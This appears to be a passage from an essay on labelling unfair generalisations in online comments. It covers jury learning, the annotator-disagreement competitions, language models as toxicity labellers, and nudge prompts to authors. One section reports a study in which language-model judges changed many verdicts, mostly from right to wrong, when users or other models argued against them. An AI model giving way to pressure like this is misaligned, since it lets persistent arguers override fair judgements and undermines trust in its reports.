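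Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's own annotators, and switching from an ordinary classifier to these juries changed 13.6 per cent of decisions. The changed decisions mostly concerned divisive comments, on which two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest. But the jury model also differed from the ordinary classifier in design, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators. The researchers also did not test whether the communities' members preferred the new decisions.

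The main objection to jury learning is that somebody still has to choose the jury, and that choice can change the outcome even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the model predicts that cyclists would rate "Cyclists think the rules don't apply to them" at 2.0 on average and drivers at 0.5. A jury of six cyclists and six drivers averages 1.25, so the site flags the comment. A jury of three cyclists and nine drivers averages 0.88, so the site publishes the comment. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would let it through even with the first jury.

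Gordon and colleagues concede that a practitioner who seats racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could blame a jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They reply that every classifier already has a hidden jury, which in this case was 74 per cent white, and that it is better to choose one openly. They propose publishing each jury's composition so that people can contest it. This defence is persuasive up to a point, since a majority vote of whoever took the job is not neutral either. But publishing the composition helps commenters only if the site has to answer their objections and also publishes its threshold.

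A jury could suit the UCC's second question well, because a site can choose jurors to fit each comment. For a remark about cyclists, it could choose cyclists, who would not have to guess how a cyclist feels. The UCC cannot support this because nobody knows which groups its annotators belonged to.

Later results show how hard it is to predict individual annotators' labels. Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for models that represent disagreement between annotators. The 2023 edition included datasets on hate speech and misogyny. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) reported that a model of individual annotators did not outperform a plain BERT model on the competition's measures. The team argued that those measures assess how well a model predicts the amount of disagreement, not each annotator's label.

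The 2025 edition did score predictions for individuals. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes four datasets, none about toxicity or hate speech. In the one with the most varied annotators, 506 people working in nine languages judged whether replies on social media were ironic. The best system got 28.9 per cent of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for a program that always gave the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that program. Systems reduced errors much more on two datasets with only four annotators each, but they could use those annotators' written explanations, which a site would not have for a new comment.

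The winning team showed a large language model many of an annotator's earlier answers and asked it to predict the next one. Adding the annotator's age, gender and similar details made little difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) came second with a similar method and conclude in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that it can predict individual annotators effectively. Their results support this for sarcasm, where the average error was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for always giving the most common answer, but barely for irony, where the figures were 0.30 and 0.32. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well such systems would predict new annotators.

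Models that learn individual annotators' habits address real disagreement but do not separate it from noise, so they may also learn annotators' misunderstandings. Better predictions would not settle whose opinion should prevail either. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in their survey, *Beyond Consensus*, that most evaluations of fairness are still descriptive rather than normative.

### Language models as labellers

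Using a language model could avoid most of the annotation. Mozes and colleagues tested two ways of adapting PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, to the UCC. The first, putting up to 12 labelled comments in the prompt, gave an AUC of 0.76 for generalisation, slightly better than BERT's 0.74 after training on the whole corpus. The second, prompt-tuning, leaves the model unchanged and learns ten artificial "words" to put in front of every comment. With 80 training examples, half of them generalisations, it reached 0.81, and with 2,000 it reached the 0.90 reported earlier. A smaller model, T5 XXL, did no better than chance with 80 examples.

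A newspaper could write 80 examples in a day and change them whenever its policy changed. This would avoid the carelessness of hurried crowdworkers, but one editor's opinions might replace the crowd's. Mozes and colleagues warn that small datasets written by one author may introduce more unintended bias, though they add that small datasets are also easier to check and correct. If the 80 examples came from the UCC instead, the model could learn misreadings that the UCC's annotators shared.

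The newspaper could also put a written policy in the prompt and use no examples. The closest thing to a trial of this is the study of news comments by Yue and Vance, who gave language models the same definitions of toxicity that human raters had received. The models applied the definitions differently from the raters. Claude Haiku flagged 22 per cent of comments, while the human majority called 7.6 per cent toxic. The model was especially likely to flag harmless comments containing "you".

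All seven models in the study had this bias. The researchers set each model to flag only as many comments as the human raters had. Even then, each was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment that used "you" or a related word at least four times as one that never did. To test whether the word itself mattered, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, and the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4 to 19.5 per cent. The pattern was as strong in comments that no rater had objected to, so the raters do not seem to have overlooked subtle rudeness. Showing the models the previous comment did not solve the problem.

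The bias also created a false trend. Replies deep in a discussion say "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12. A researcher who checked only Haiku's overall agreement with people could miss this, because Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report a clear rise or a clear fall. Similarly, a model might agree well with people about generalisations overall and still be too strict about one group. The study did not cover generalisations, so nobody knows whether these models would judge "You cyclists never stop" more harshly than "Cyclists never stop".

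Human annotators have biases too, but not all the same ones, and a majority vote can overrule an unusual opinion. Asking one model several times doesn't give this protection. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments again, only 2.4 per cent of its flags changed. Five Haiku "annotators" would therefore have a high alpha and repeat the same mistake about "you". A panel of different models helps only where their mistakes differ, and all seven models made the mistake about "you".

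A model's verdicts can also change when the prompt is altered or the verdict is challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text. Changes that should not matter, such as repeating the question or adding a random string of characters, altered 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted objections from a user altered 25 to 71 per cent, and counterarguments from another language model altered 62 to 91 per cent.

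Only the 2 to 9 per cent figure applies to a site that asks a model for one verdict and acts on it. That figure is probably too high for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose borderline cases and toxicity was among the steadier subjects. The larger figures matter if a site lets commenters appeal to the model. In the tasks with known answers, most changes under pressure were from right to wrong, so a commenter who kept arguing could get an unfair remark published, while one who argued less could have a fair remark removed. The study did not put people under the same pressure, so it does not show that human moderators are steadier.

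In the same study, a model was generally more likely to change its verdict on a comment if the nine models had disagreed about it at the start. A site could send such comments to human moderators, which would be a form of abstention that does not depend on a single model's confidence. This would still miss errors that all the models share.

People can also correct a model's totals by labelling a sample. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of 10,000 comments as unfair generalisations. Moderators read 200 of the flagged comments, chosen at random, and agree with 60 of the flags. They also read 200 of the unflagged comments and find two that the model missed. The best estimate is 30 per cent of 2,000 plus 1 per cent of 8,000, or 680 unfair generalisations. Yue and Vance developed a more efficient method on the same principle, and 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. This approach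 works for counts and trends, such as whether remarks about immigrants are becoming more hostile. It does not identify which of the other 1,800 flags are wrong, and it corrects the totals only to match the opinions of the people who label the sample.

Language models therefore remove some sources of noise, such as fatigue and haste, but replace the varied biases of many annotators with biases that affect every label in the same way. This is acceptable when the labels are used to find comments that a person should read, but not when they become training data that nobody checks, because the next classifier would learn the model's bias.

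### Asking authors to reconsider

The rarity of unfair generalisations supports the advice of Price and colleagues to use the UCC first to prompt commenters, not to remove comments automatically. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 200 are unfair generalisations, and its classifier catches 57 per cent of these and flags 5 per cent of the rest. Those rates would be plausible for an AUC of 0.90, the best result on the UCC. The classifier would flag 114 unfair comments and 490 acceptable ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

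Automatic removal costs 490 people an acceptable comment, while a prompt only shows them an unnecessary message and lets them post anyway. If one in 20 of them gives up, the site loses about 25 acceptable comments. If one in five people who write unfair comments rewrites them, 23 of those comments improve. These response rates are invented, and other rates could make the balance better or worse, but a mistaken prompt does much less damage than a mistaken removal.

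A prompt also suits a label that people disagree about. The site can say that some cyclists might find a remark unfair, without ruling that it is, and leave the decision to the author. The author knows what the comment meant and may have read the discussion, which was not part of the classifier's input. This advantage is lost if the software holds back any comment whose author ignores the warning, as Coral's does.

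However, prompts do not make a biased classifier fair. If the classifier reacts to the word "immigrant", the site will warn the woman who praised the clinic staff that her comment might offend people, but not the cyclist who wrote the same sentence. She can still post, but someone who gets such warnings every week may stop commenting. A site should count prompts on acceptable comments separately for each group mentioned, as it would count removals.

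It is also uncertain whether prompts would improve generalisations. In the Twitter trial mentioned earlier, prompts reduced offensive replies, but an author can make a reply less offensive by deleting a swearword. An author warned about a generalisation might just add "many", which may change little for readers, as the debate over generics suggests.

A site could test the prompt by showing it to a random half of the authors whose comments score above its threshold. Annotators, including members of the groups mentioned, would then judge the published versions without knowing which authors had seen the prompt. The site would also need to record how many authors in each half abandoned their comments and which groups those drafts mentioned. Otherwise, a prompt that discouraged people from posting harmless comments about immigrants could look successful because the remaining comments would contain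 fewer unfair generalisations.
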